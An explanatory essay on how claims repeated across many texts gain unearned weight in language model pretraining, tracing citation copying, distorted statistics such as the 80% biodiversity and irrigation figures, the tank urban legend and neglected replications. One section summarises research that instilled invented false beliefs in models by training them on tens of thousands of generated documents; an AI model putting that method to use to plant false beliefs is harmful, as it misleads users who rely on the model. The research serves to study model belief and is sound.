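# How repeated claims gain weight in language model pretraining

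## What it means for a model to learn a repeated claim

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of human writing, which is also the source of most of what it can tell a user about the world. Writers repeat one another, so some claims occur in the collection thousands of times and others only once. Claims that occur more often don't necessarily have more evidence behind them. A famous statistic, for example, may come from a single study or a misreading of one.

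One widely repeated claim is that 80% of the world's biodiversity lies in the territories of Indigenous Peoples. United Nations agencies, journalists, conservation biologists and campaigners have used the figure for about twenty years. In *A baseless statistic could harm the Indigenous Peoples it is meant to support*, Fernández-Llamazares, Fa and colleagues (2024) looked for its origin. They found the figure in 348 documents, 186 of them peer-reviewed journal articles, and found only two documents that questioned it. The earliest statement of it, in a 2002 UN report, gave no source. A 2008 World Bank report, which probably did most to spread the figure among academics, cited a World Resources Institute publication. The closest passage in that publication concerns seven communities in the Philippines that had kept over 80% of their original high-biodiversity forest cover. The oldest possible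 source is a 2001 encyclopedia chapter, whose author wrote that Indigenous peoples inhabit nearly 80% of the world's terrestrial ecoregions. That is a count of regions with at least one Indigenous people in them, and it is not evidence of where species live. Nobody could have measured the share, because millions of species have not yet been scientifically described. Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues, three of whom identify as Indigenous, object to the number but stress that good evidence supports the broader point about Indigenous stewardship.

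The 80% figure is a *canonical claim*, meaning a finding, figure or anecdote that a field or the public repeats as settled, usually without returning to the source. Nearly all of the 348 documents are *derivative texts* for this claim, because they take it from an earlier text and add no new evidence. A statement's *provenance* is the chain of sources through which it came to be written. *Amplification* is the apparent growth in support for a claim through texts that contain no data on it.

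### From text to prediction

Before training begins, software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. A token averages around four characters, the rate that *Manacá-1B* (2026), a paper on a Brazilian-Portuguese model, uses for its estimates. The whole body of training text is the *corpus*. For example, the corpus described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model, contains about 6 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% come from 3.15 billion web pages and 13.6% from academic PDFs. Some corpora are larger. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a target of about 20 trillion tokens for a Japanese model.

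*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training program then computes the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did follow. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to slightly reduce the loss on that token. If the text is "Indigenous territories contain 80% of the world's" and the next word is "biodiversity", the adjustment makes "biodiversity" more probable after those words. The calculation is the same whether the sentence is true, false or meant as a joke.

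An *exposure* is one instance of the model training on a statement of a claim, in any wording. Each exposure adds its own terms to the total loss that training minimises. Even if all 348 documents were in a corpus like Olmo 3's, they would be a tiny part of it. But a prediction depends mostly on how similar passages continue, and very few passages on this subject continue with an objection.

Researchers in this area mostly set aside the philosophical question of whether a program can believe anything. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) use "belief" to mean only that a model behaves as if it held one. Here, *learned belief* similarly means a stable tendency to assert a claim, and to reason from it, across differently worded questions.

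Learning a claim takes more than being able to recite it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested for this with false claims they had invented, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the correct temperature is 350°F). They asked models to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and checked which temperature the answer was based on. They also argued with the models, and compared the models' internal activity on the false claims with their activity on true statements. A model that was only given the claim in its instructions used it in such tasks but often gave it up when challenged.

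Further training on documents instilled false claims more deeply. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues wrote one detailed account of a world in which it was true, generated 40,000 documents from that account, and trained an existing model on them. Plausible falsehoods then passed most of the tests, but belief in blatant ones, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity, remained fragile. All 40,000 documents derived from one invented account, so they contained no evidence for the claim. Half of the training documents concerned that claim, a far higher concentration than in ordinary pretraining. The experiment therefore showed that derivative text can be enough to teach a model a belief, but left open how much of it pretraining would need.

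### Four kinds of repetition

An *exact copy* is the same text at another web address, such as a news-agency story on two newspapers' sites. A *near-duplicate* shares most but not all of its wording with another text, such as the same story with a new headline and a trimmed last paragraph. A *paraphrase* states the claim in substantially different words, as when a columnist writes that four-fifths of Earth's living variety survives on Indigenous land. *Independent confirmation* occurs when someone investigates the question again with new data and reaches the same answer.

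Exact copies, near-duplicates and paraphrases of a claim differ only in wording. A confirmation adds independent evidence, but its wording may not show this. Two laboratories that have never been in contact can report a result in almost the same sentence, and two essays with no phrase in common can both rest on one press release. Software that compares texts can therefore detect copied wording much more easily than copied claims.

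Paraphrase can also change the claim, which is how "ecoregions inhabited" could become "biodiversity found", and how one journal article arrived at 85%. Variety seems to help a model learn a claim more thoroughly. When Slocum and colleagues held the number of documents at 40,000, models trained on rewordings of the account did about as well on direct questions as models trained on many different types of documents, but much worse on indirect tests.

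Independent mistakes usually differ from one another, while copied mistakes are all the same. If ten teams each measure something badly, one might get 55% and another 71%, but ten authors who copy a wrong figure of 80% will all write 80%. A mistake that takes the same form wherever it appears is a *coherent error*. Scattered errors split a model's probability among several continuations, whereas a coherent error concentrates all of it on one.

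### What a copy is worth

Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence should change a degree of confidence, puts numbers on the difference between copies and confirmations. In terms of odds it reads:

odds after a report = odds before it × P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if the claim is false)

The *likelihood ratio* of a report is the probability of getting it if the claim is true divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Suppose an investigator reports in favour of a claim 75% of the time if it is true and 25% of the time if it is false. A favourable report then has a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1. Ten independent favourable reports multiply the odds by 3^10 = 59,049, so a sceptic who began at 100 to 1 against the claim should end at about 590 to 1 for it. Independence here means that, once the truth or falsity of the claim is fixed, one investigator's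 result carries no information about another's.

Now suppose there is only one investigation, and the sceptic reads ten exact copies of its report. The first copy multiplies the odds by 3. Once the sceptic has read the first, the other nine would read the same whether the claim was true or false, so each has a ratio of 1, and all ten together multiply the odds by 3. The sceptic should still give the claim a probability of less than 3%.

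In remark 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses a person who is unsure of a train's departure time and checks it by recalling a page of the timetable. He argues that the remembered page cannot confirm the remembered time if nothing can test the page itself, because to justify something is to appeal to an independent authority. He compares this to buying "several copies of today's morning paper" to make sure that its contents are true. Wittgenstein was writing about private memory and meaning, but the comparison also applies to repeated claims in pretraining data.

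Extra copies of a newspaper are excellent evidence of what the paper printed, though not of whether it is true. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what texts contain, and copies are proper evidence for that task too. But they can mislead a user who takes the model's prediction as an answer about the world.

Most real literatures lie somewhere between ten separate investigations and one. If a reader knows that ten reports rest on four separate investigations, the multiplier is 3^4 = 81. Usually the reader does not know the number of investigations, and cannot calculate the multiplier from the strength of each report alone. *Argument Screens Off Authority* points out that the combined force of two pieces of evidence depends on how they are related as well as on the force of each.

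In a simple model of partial dependence, each of the nine later authors copies the first report with probability *c* and otherwise investigates independently, with the 75% and 25% rates above. A later favourable report then has a likelihood ratio of (*c* + 0.75(1 − *c*)) / (*c* + 0.25(1 − *c*)). At *c* = 0.5 this is 0.875 / 0.625 = 1.4, and the ten reports together multiply the odds by 3 × 1.4^9, or about 62.

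| Chance that a later author copied | Ten favourable reports multiply the odds by | Equivalent number of independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59,049 | 10 |
| 10% | about 7,480 | 8.1 |
| 50% | about 62 | 3.8 |
| 90% | about 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 3 | 1 |

This assumes that the first report was evidence for the claim. If the 80% figure began as a misreading of a sentence about ecoregions, its starting ratio is close to 1, and copying cannot raise it.

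### The illusion of consensus

People also give a claim extra weight when its repetitions all trace back to one source. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five experiments with 240 adults each. In the first, participants read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, plus one pessimistic article. A second group read the same mix, but the four optimistic articles all cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. On a 100-point scale, confidence was 15 points higher in the first group than in the third, and 13 points higher in the second group than in the third. The 2-point difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant. Inattention does not explain the result, since participants could identify which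 experts the articles had cited.

The pattern held when student essays replaced the articles, with gains of 12 and 11 points, and when participants had to recall the sources before giving their rating. In the fourth experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked participants which kind of agreement was more believable, and half chose separate sources. Even among that half, the repeated source raised confidence by 14 points, compared with 20 for separate sources. This gap was not significant either, though with only half the sample, the test could have missed a modest real difference.

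In the fifth experiment, participants judged whether a bear had appeared on a school campus, based on reports from students who said they had or had not seen it. Four witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, while one witness cited four times raised it by only 4. So people can discount copies, at least when it is obvious what a separate source would add. This is less clear with economic forecasters. Four of them may all have worked from the same official statistics, so a reader might reasonably doubt that they amount to four sources. Later work by Saoirse Connor Desai's team fits this reading. According to UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022), the illusion shrank when people learned how the original sources had used evidence.

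In the experiments of *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), every model tested favoured information that was repeated in its prompt, even though the repetition came with no new source. Instructing the models to attend to credibility weakened this preference but did not remove it. These results concern text in a prompt, and pretraining works differently. *Layer of Truth* (2025) draws only an analogy between training on repeated falsehoods and the *illusory truth effect*, the finding that people rate a statement as truer after meeting it repeatedly, even when they know better.

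### When frequency is evidence

How often a claim is repeated can still be evidence that it is true. People often repeat claims because they are true, and they drop many false ones. An editor who passes every true claim and rejects one false claim in five gives each claim that gets through a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. If ten such editors check a claim independently and all pass it, the odds that it is true rise by a factor of about 9, although none of them has collected any data. Yousif and colleagues raise the possibility that their participants assumed several authors cited the same source because it was the best one. Similarly, Lahno recounts in *Challenging the Majority Rule* that the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists agreement from additional experts among the reasons a novice might have for trusting one expert over another.

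For most everyday facts, a model that learns the most frequent claims will mostly learn true ones. Thousands of writers have been to Paris or looked at a map, and those who get its location wrong make different mistakes, so the correct location is the most common answer.

The argument is weaker when few people can check the claim, as is often the case with canonical claims. The ten editors' checks count separately only if the editors have separate ways of checking. If they all rely on one journal's reputation, their checks count as one. The 80% figure passed peer review in 186 articles, and the fact-checking service GigaFact confirmed it as true.

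A model could in principle use more than a claim's frequency, because training text also contains citations, institutions and names. Slocum and colleagues tested whether the source matters by rewriting their synthetic documents so that the false claims came from well-known people and institutions, from invented ones, or from nobody identifiable. The models took up the claims about equally well in all three cases. Replacing technical vocabulary with lay language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is hard to isolate.

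## How one finding becomes thousands of texts

Most findings first appear in a single paper. Later authors cite that paper, other authors cite those authors, and eventually journalists, textbook writers and people with websites repeat the claim, often without citing anyone. Each retelling adds a text that a language model may later train on, but very few retellings add new data. The academic part of the chain is the easiest to follow because citations record where the claim supposedly came from.

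### Copied references

Scientists sometimes copy a reference from another paper's list instead of taking it from the source itself. In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints to estimate how often they do this.

One study examined citations to twelve well-known physics papers. A reference gives a year, a volume and a page number, and an author can mistype any digit. One of the twelve papers, from 1973, had 4,301 citations by late 2002, and 196 of those contained a misprint. There were only 45 different misprints, and one of them, a wrong page number, appeared 78 times. Most of the misprints would have differed if each author had made their own mistake. Probably one author mistyped the page number and most of the others copied it, directly or through someone else.

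For a rough estimate, assume that whoever first made each misprint had consulted the original, and that everyone who repeated it had copied. Then 45 of the 196 consulted the original, or 23%. But someone who copies a reference can also add a new misprint, so Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model that allows for this. Each new author comes across the reference in a randomly chosen paper that already cites the work. With probability *R* the author takes the details from the original, and otherwise copies them from the citing paper. Either way, the author adds a new misprint with the same small probability. Once the mix of misprints has settled down, the model gives

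*R* = (*D* / *T*) × (*N* − *T*) / (*N* − *D*)

where *N* is the number of citations, *T* the number with a misprint, and *D* the number of different misprints. For the 1973 paper, *R* is 0.22. The twelve papers range from 0.11 to 0.58, and simulations that assumed one value for all of them put it at about 0.2. Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that scientists copy about 70–90% of their citations.

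Some repeated misprints have other causes. A few authors repeated their own mistakes in later papers, and allowing for this raises the rough estimate from 23% to 29%. Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 misprints against the articles and found that 16 were errors in the citation database. Some slips are also more likely than others, but the wrong page number that appeared 78 times would have to account for about 40% of all slips to appear that often by chance.

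It is harder to show that people who copy a citation have not read the paper, since an author may read a paper carefully and still take its page number from a list. Simkin and Roychowdhury call copiers "non-readers", but they concede that they cannot prove copiers didn't read the papers. Their data are also over twenty years old. Reference software now fills in page numbers automatically, and *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis*, an online catalogue of academic urban legends, points out that this would hide copying without making anyone read more. The catalogue also offers a different kind of evidence, several books that the psychologist David McClelland published through his own consulting company. Some have hundreds of citations, yet they do not appear in WorldCat, the international library catalogue, and no bookseller seems to have them.

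Authors copy wording as well as page numbers. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a study of a passage by Ortega that Cole and Cole had quoted with three distortions. Of the seven later papers that cited Cole and Cole and also quoted the passage, six repeated all three distortions.

### Lost qualifications

In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a short letter reporting that addiction was rare in hospital patients treated with narcotics. By 2017 more than 600 publications had cited it, and fewer than 20% of them mentioned that the patients were in hospital. Many cited it as evidence that opioid prescriptions were safe in general, and the resulting belief contributed to the opioid epidemic. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) recounts this case and then measures how closely citations match their sources on a much larger scale.

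Their software took sentences that report another paper's finding and paired each with the most similar sentence about results or conclusions in the cited paper. This produced about 13 million pairs. A trained model then scored each pair from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (identical claims), and most scores fell around 3.5. Scores were higher when authors cited their own work, their own field, recent papers or papers that were free to read. Canonical claims often come from older papers, where the match tends to be worse.

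Chen and colleagues also looked for a "telephone effect", named after the game in which a whispered message changes as it passes from player to player. They compared about 50,000 pairs of papers, matched by year and field. Both papers in a pair cited the same claim from the same original, but one also cited an intermediary that had itself cited the original. Papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower, and they tended to match the original less closely when the intermediary did too.

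A difference of 0.06 on a scale from 1 to 5 is very small. The score also cannot distinguish a mistake from a reasonable generalisation, and some claims may be hard to summarise, which would lower the scores of both the intermediary and the later paper. But the comparison could also miss much of the copying, because an author who takes a claim from a review without citing the review counts as having used only the original.

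Human checkers give a clearer estimate of how many citations are wrong. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies in which researchers compared 32,074 statements with the sources cited for them. (A "quotation" here is any statement attributed to a source, with or without quotation marks.) They estimate that 16.9% were wrong in some way, and that 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. Results varied so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. The rate has not improved since the 1980s.

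*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, an earlier analysis by the same two researchers (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the total at 25.4%. Many of the original studies counted references instead of statements, although authors cite a typical reference about one and a half times per paper. The new total is lower because the new analysis corrects for this. The same correction lowers the rate in the older set of studies to 17.0%. The correction may be too large, since the rate was 21.5% in the studies that needed no adjustment.

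If each retelling of a claim had an independent 8% chance of seriously misrepresenting the text before it, about a third of claims would be seriously misrepresented at least once in five retellings (1 − 0.92^5 = 0.34). Famous papers seem to be misrepresented too. Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, had a language model check 2,898 citations to the 100 most cited papers in an open-access medical archive, and it judged 34% of them wrong. That figure is rough, because the model was right only 69% of the time in testing.

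### Two figures about irrigation

Scientists and officials often write that irrigated farming produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) traces these figures through 3,693 documents from 1966 to 2024, 768 for the crop figure and 2,925 for the water figure. Authors tend to put the figures in the first lines of an introduction to show why their study matters, and they rarely dispute them.

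Puy and colleagues found the documents by searching a full-text database for groups of words such as "irrigation", "water", "global" and "70" within 25 words of one another. They checked each result for the claim and recorded what supported it. If the support was a citation to another document, they looked that one up and checked it the same way. Some documents contained original data or calculations, some cited a source, and some stated the figure without a source or data. Others did not contain the figure at all, although later authors had cited them for it.

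The team then traced *citation paths*, which are sequences of citations linking one document to another. If A cites B and B cites C, the paths are A to B, B to C, and A to C through B. In the food network, about 40% of paths led to documents that did not contain the figure, and another 40% to documents that stated it without data or a source. In the water network, each of these shares was about 30%. In total, about 80% of food paths and 60% of water paths led to no data supporting the figure. A further 11% of paths ended in documents the team could not obtain.

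These totals are approximate. The formula in the paper's methods section counts the documents that lead to each kind of ending, so a document that leads to both may be counted twice.

According to the paper's summary, only about 1.5% of the documents cited for the figures contained original data. The results section instead gives 1.5% as the share of endpoints, the documents where chains of citation end, that contained original data. Endpoints make up about 30% of each network, so a reader could mistake them for roughly 1,100 separate sources. If 1.5% of them contain data, fewer than twenty do. One endpoint without data is a 2014 United Nations report on water and energy, which at least six documents cite for the 40% figure even though the report does not contain it.

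The earliest source with data for the food figure is a 1974 Russian book by M. I. L'vovich. He estimated from assumptions about land use and yields that irrigation would need to supply 40% of *grain* in 2000. Only one document in the network cites him. The most cited source for both figures is Aquastat, a database run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Its data on irrigated grain cover only 47 countries, none of them in Europe or the Americas, and have not changed since 1995. No author cited Aquastat for the 40% figure until 2012, when the figure had been circulating for decades.

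The claims also changed as they spread. One author cited a document that gave a range of 40–45% but wrote only "40%". Others turned "up to 40%" into a definite figure or a minimum. A qualified claim became unqualified in about 9% of paths, and the reverse happened in about 8%. Some authors changed the subject of the claim, so a share of calories became a share of food, or water withdrawn became water consumed. The last change matters because much of the water that farmers withdraw flows back into rivers and aquifers, where others can use it.

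Puy and colleagues then asked what the available data would support. For food, they calculated the share of wheat and maize that comes from irrigated land:

irrigated share = (irrigated yield × irrigated area) / (total output from irrigated and rainfed land)

They repeated the calculation many times with different combinations of published values. Most of the disagreement is about how much rainfed farmland exists, with estimates from 700 to 1,600 million hectares. Suppose there are 300 million irrigated hectares, and yields are 4.5 tonnes per hectare with irrigation and 3.5 without. Irrigated land then produces 36% of the total with the lowest estimate of rainfed land and 19% with the highest.

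Across simulations, the share of grain ranged from 18% to 50%, and four out of five simulations gave less than 40%. Irrigation's share of water withdrawals ranged from 45% to 90%, but 95% of simulations fell between 70% and 85%. These ranges may be too narrow, since the models behind the water estimates share some of their inputs. The grain range covers only two grains, so it does not directly test a claim about all crops.

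The water figure is probably roughly right. Irrigation is very probably the largest use of fresh water, though its share may well be higher than 70%. The food figure looks too high, but it is still possible. So a claim can reach thousands of texts through bad citations and still be roughly right. Counting the texts would not have helped anyone tell which figure was sounder.

### How a hypothesis became a fact

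Puy and colleagues took their method from a study of a muscle disease, inclusion body myositis. A protein called beta amyloid builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers believed that the muscle fibres of myositis patients also produce beta amyloid, and that the protein injures the fibres. For *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Greenberg (2009) collected every English-language paper in the medical database PubMed that addressed this belief. He found 242 papers and 675 citations between them, which formed 220,553 supporting citation paths.

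The number of citation paths grows much faster than the number of papers. If ten papers each cite all the earlier ones, they contain only 45 citations, but 511 different paths lead back to the first paper. The path count therefore mainly reflects how densely the authors cited one another. A language model is trained on the papers, not the paths, so the 242 papers are a better guide to its exposure than the 220,553 paths.

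Greenberg describes three kinds of distortion. One is *citation bias*, the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. In this case, four papers with supporting data, all from one laboratory, received 94% of the citations to experimental results, while six papers with conflicting data received the other 6%.

*Amplification* came largely from citations to reviews, which contained no data of their own. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold and supporting paths 777-fold.

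*Invention* is Greenberg's term for creating facts through citation. Several papers suggested that beta amyloid might appear before other signs of damage, and later authors cited them but stated this as established. Of the 37 citations supporting the idea, nine led to papers that did not mention the timing. Authors also cited conference abstracts as if they were full papers. In another case, a study had found no beta amyloid or related protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation. Within ten years, those three citations had led to 7,848 supporting paths.

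The same habits affected funding. Greenberg obtained nine successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health that discussed the belief, and found citation bias or invention in eight. Some applicants used an invented fact to justify their proposed research. Grants awarded on that basis can fund more papers that repeat the claim.

Greenberg did not test whether the belief was true. He also classified the statements himself, although a colleague checked 17% of the papers. More importantly, neither Greenberg nor Puy and colleagues chose their claims at random, so their studies show how support for a claim can outgrow its data, but not how often this happens.

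### Where citations concentrate

A small number of documents attract a large share of citations. In the irrigation study, the ten most cited documents made up less than 1.5% of the food network and 0.3% of the water network, but received about 20% of direct citations. Apart from the two UN databases, Aquastat and Faostat, none of these documents contained original data for the figures. In the beta amyloid literature, 63% of all citation paths ran through a single review, and 95% ran through four reviews by the same research group. If one of those reviews contained an error, later papers could easily all repeat it.

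Physics shows a similar pattern. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, looked at about 18,500 papers published in *Physical Review D* between 1975 and 1994. By 1997 these had about 330,000 citations, or 18 each on average. But 44 of the papers (0.24%) had at least 500 citations each, which together made up at least 6.7% of the total.

If every citation had gone to a paper at random, the chance of any given paper reaching 500 citations would have been around 1 in 10^500. Simkin and Roychowdhury show that copying could explain how some papers get that many. In their model, a scientist picks five random papers, cites them, and also copies each of their references with 14% probability. Papers with many citations appear in more reference lists, so other scientists are more likely to copy them. The model predicts that 1 paper in 420 will reach 500 citations, or 44 out of 18,500.

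Simkin and Roychowdhury chose the five papers and the 14% to fit the same data, which makes the match less impressive. Their result shows that copying alone could make some papers famous, though quality may also have had an effect.

### Press, textbooks and the web

Outside academic journals, the references often disappear. Even policy documents rarely gave a source for the irrigation figures. Puy and colleagues mention two other numbers that spread through the news. In 2017 the *Guardian* and CNBC reported that 100 companies were responsible for 71% of global emissions, but the underlying study covered only emissions from fossil fuels and cement. The following year, Starbucks and Marriott banned plastic straws amid reports that Americans used 500 million a day, a number that came from a nine-year-old's estimate.

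A well-known AI story shows how much a claim can change once people stop citing its source. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot tanks in photographs. It works perfectly at first but fails on new pictures. The researchers then realise that they photographed the tanks in one kind of weather and the empty landscapes in another, so the program has learned to recognise the weather. People tell the story as a warning about choosing training data carelessly.

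*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects more than twenty versions. The earliest in print is a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called it a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus told it again in a book the same year, and left that word out. Later versions disagree on almost every detail:

| Year | Where the story appeared | What the program was looking for | What it had learned |
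|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Article | Tanks behind trees | Sunny days meant tanks |
| 1998 | Web page | Tanks behind trees | Cloudy days meant tanks |
| 2002 | University lecture | Enemy tanks in the 1991 Gulf War | Hazy pictures meant enemies |
| 2003 | Computer science textbook | Tanks behind trees and bushes | Cloudy days meant tanks |
| 2011 | Video of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky | Camouflaged tanks | One roll of film was darker |
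| 2012 | Beginner's guide to AI | Tanks on an army range | Morning shadows meant tanks |
| 2017 | *New York Times* | American and Russian tanks | Sunny days meant American tanks |

The textbook presents the story as a real military project. The 1998 web page includes the caveat that the story "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter". One person remembered hearing a version in 1984 with pigeons in place of the neural network.

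The tank story most likely began with a question from an audience member. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, at which a speaker described training a network to detect tanks. Fredkin stood up and pointed out that the pictures with tanks came from a sunny day and the others from a cloudy one. He suggested that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. No one appears to have checked whether he was right.

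The essay connects his question with a project at Philco-Ford in the early 1960s. Engineers there built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, and one of them later wrote that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their early studies already described a way to remove differences in overall brightness. If this was the work Fredkin heard about, he was probably wrong about it, and the engineers were not free to publish the results that could have shown he was wrong.

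This account depends partly on guesswork. Fredkin was recalling a meeting from half a century before, and he does not name the speaker in his email. A failed search also can't prove that no such accident happened. *Detecting Tanks*, a separate attempt to trace the story, found a promising set of military images but ruled it out because the story was already in print in 1992. Still, no version names the researchers who supposedly made the mistake, and the details conflict too much to all come from a single real event.

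The essay now also appears in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, as a report on an incident titled "Image Classification of Battle Tanks". The essay quotes so many of the versions it disputes that a training set with this one page would contain the tank story more than twenty times.

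## Why corrections and dissent are repeated less

Few people bother to dispute a claim until it is well known. By then many texts already repeat it, and most of them stay in print or online even if someone later publishes a correction or an objection.

Most findings are never tested by *replication*, in which researchers repeat a study to see whether its result holds. According to figures collected in *Do Replications Receive Fewer Citations?* (Coupé, Logchies and Reed, 2024), researchers have replicated about 1% of studies in psychology and 0.1% in economics.

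The replications that do appear attract much less attention than the studies they test. Coupé and colleagues compared 428 economics replications with their originals, counting citations only from the year of the replication. The originals averaged 35 citations a year and the replications 3. Only about 11 of the 428 replications were cited at least as often as the original. The gap is partly because economists tend to replicate famous papers. When Coupé and colleagues compared the replications with ordinary papers instead, the replications received between half and three times as many citations, depending on the comparison group and the kind of average. Replications may therefore get about as much attention as ordinary papers and still be cited far less than the famous papers they test.

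### Selective citation

Authors can also widen the gap by citing mainly the evidence that agrees with them. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* (Leng, 2018) examined a case in which the evidence stayed the same for years. Between 1965 and 1968, researchers published four randomised trials of fat-controlled diets for people who already had heart disease. The Oslo trial found fewer repeat heart attacks among patients on the diet but no significant difference in overall deaths, and its report recommended the diet. The other three research teams concluded that their results did not support such diets. No other trial of this kind reported full results before December 1984, when a panel at the US National Institutes of Health endorsed dietary treatment.

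Leng found 62 reviews from 1969 to 1984 that discussed at least one of the four trials, and classified each review by its conclusion about the trial evidence.

| Verdict of the review | Number of reviews | Citations to the Oslo trial | Citations to the other three trials | Share of possible citations made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the diet | 28 | 28 | 9 | 33% |
| Neutral | 17 | 17 | 29 | 68% |
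| Does not support the diet | 17 | 12 | 26 | 56% |

Of the 28 supportive reviews, 23 cited only the Oslo trial. The unsupportive reviews were also selective, but less often. Five of the 17 cited only unfavourable trials, and three others cited only the Oslo trial but still concluded against the diet.

These counts can't show whether the reviewers ignored the other trials or had never heard of them. Someone who knew only the Oslo trial would naturally write a supportive review, and anyone who borrowed that review's reference list would omit the other trials too. The Oslo trial was also the only one with statistically significant results, which tend to attract citations, but that alone would not explain why supporters and critics cited such different evidence.

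By 2017, the 17 unsupportive reviews had 1,017 citations in total, compared with 651 for the 28 supportive ones. Leng stresses that the study has no bearing on whether the dietary advice is right, because researchers have studied the question much more since the 1980s.

Selective citation was much weaker in a dispute over whether swimming in chlorinated pools gives children asthma. In *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*, Duyx, Urlings and colleagues (2017) found 36 articles on the question and identified all 570 cases in which one could have cited another already in print. The articles made 191 of these possible citations, or 34%. Articles that concluded in favour of a link received 42% of their possible citations, compared with 32% for those that concluded against it. The odds of being cited were 1.8 times as high for supportive articles, but this result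 did not hold across different versions of the analysis.

Shared authorship and study size mattered more. The odds of a citation were about five times as high if the two articles shared an author, and nearly six times as high for the largest studies as for the smallest. Favouring large studies is reasonable, since they usually provide better evidence. Duyx and colleagues conclude that researchers in this field cite selectively, but that the evidence for selection based on a study's results is not very strong.

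### An objection that surgeons rarely cited

When bowel cancer spreads to the lungs, surgeons sometimes cut out the new tumours, an operation called pulmonary metastasectomy. *Clinical reports of pulmonary metastasectomy for colorectal cancer* (Fiorentino, Vasilakis and Treasure, 2011) traced the citations in 51 reports on patients who had the operation. About 30–50% of the patients were alive five years later, and the reports attributed their survival to the operation. None of the reports compared these patients with similar patients who did not have surgery.

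The Swedish surgeon Åberg raised this problem in 1980. Surgeons operate on patients whose cancer is growing slowly, and some of these patients would have lived for years anyway. In *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, Treasure (2014) gives an example in which 50 of 1,000 patients will live a long time with or without surgery, and surgeons choose 100 patients who include all 50. Half of the patients who have surgery will then be long-term survivors, even if the surgery does nothing.

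Only two of the 51 reports cited Åberg's 1980 paper or a later editorial in which he made the same argument, while 14 cited a 1944 lecture by the American surgeon Alfred Blalock. Blalock mentioned removing an entire lung from a patient whose tumour had spread from elsewhere, but his point was that the operation was now possible. He later became famous for a heart operation, which may have made him an attractive name to cite.

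Low counts were common in the network, where 203 of the 344 papers had only one citation. The comparison with Blalock is stronger evidence, because Åberg's titles name the operation and any literature search would have found them. However, Treasure was not a neutral observer, since he had publicly questioned the operation in 2007 and was helping to plan a trial of it.

Confidence in a treatment can also keep contrary evidence from appearing at all. Treasure describes a trial that ran from 1982 to 1993, in which doctors used a blood test to find returning bowel cancer early and operate again. Of the 108 patients assigned to this approach, 91 died, compared with 88 of 108 in the other group. Its organisers stopped reporting results in 1994, and the full results came out only years later, through an initiative to recover abandoned trials. In 1994, one group of surgeons wrote that trials of a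 similar operation on the liver would be "not only obsolete but unethical".

*Pulmonary Metastasectomy in Colorectal Cancer* (Milosevic, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) eventually reported a randomised trial of the lung operation in 93 patients. Those assigned to no operation survived much better than doctors had assumed, though a trial that small cannot rule out a modest benefit from surgery. *Metastasectomy for colorectal pulmonary metastases* (van Dorp, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), a survey of surgeons, found that they still had no consensus.

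### After a failed replication

Even a prominent failure to replicate a study may have little effect on how often others cite the study. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers from three large replication projects covering psychology, economics, and social science in the journals *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that replicated. The gap was about 16 citations a year and did not shrink significantly after the projects published their results.

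Serra-Garcia and Gneezy then checked later citations of 34 of the papers that had failed to replicate. Only 12% acknowledged the failure or any conflicting evidence. The share was 15% for the *Nature* and *Science* papers, 12% for psychology and 9% for economics.

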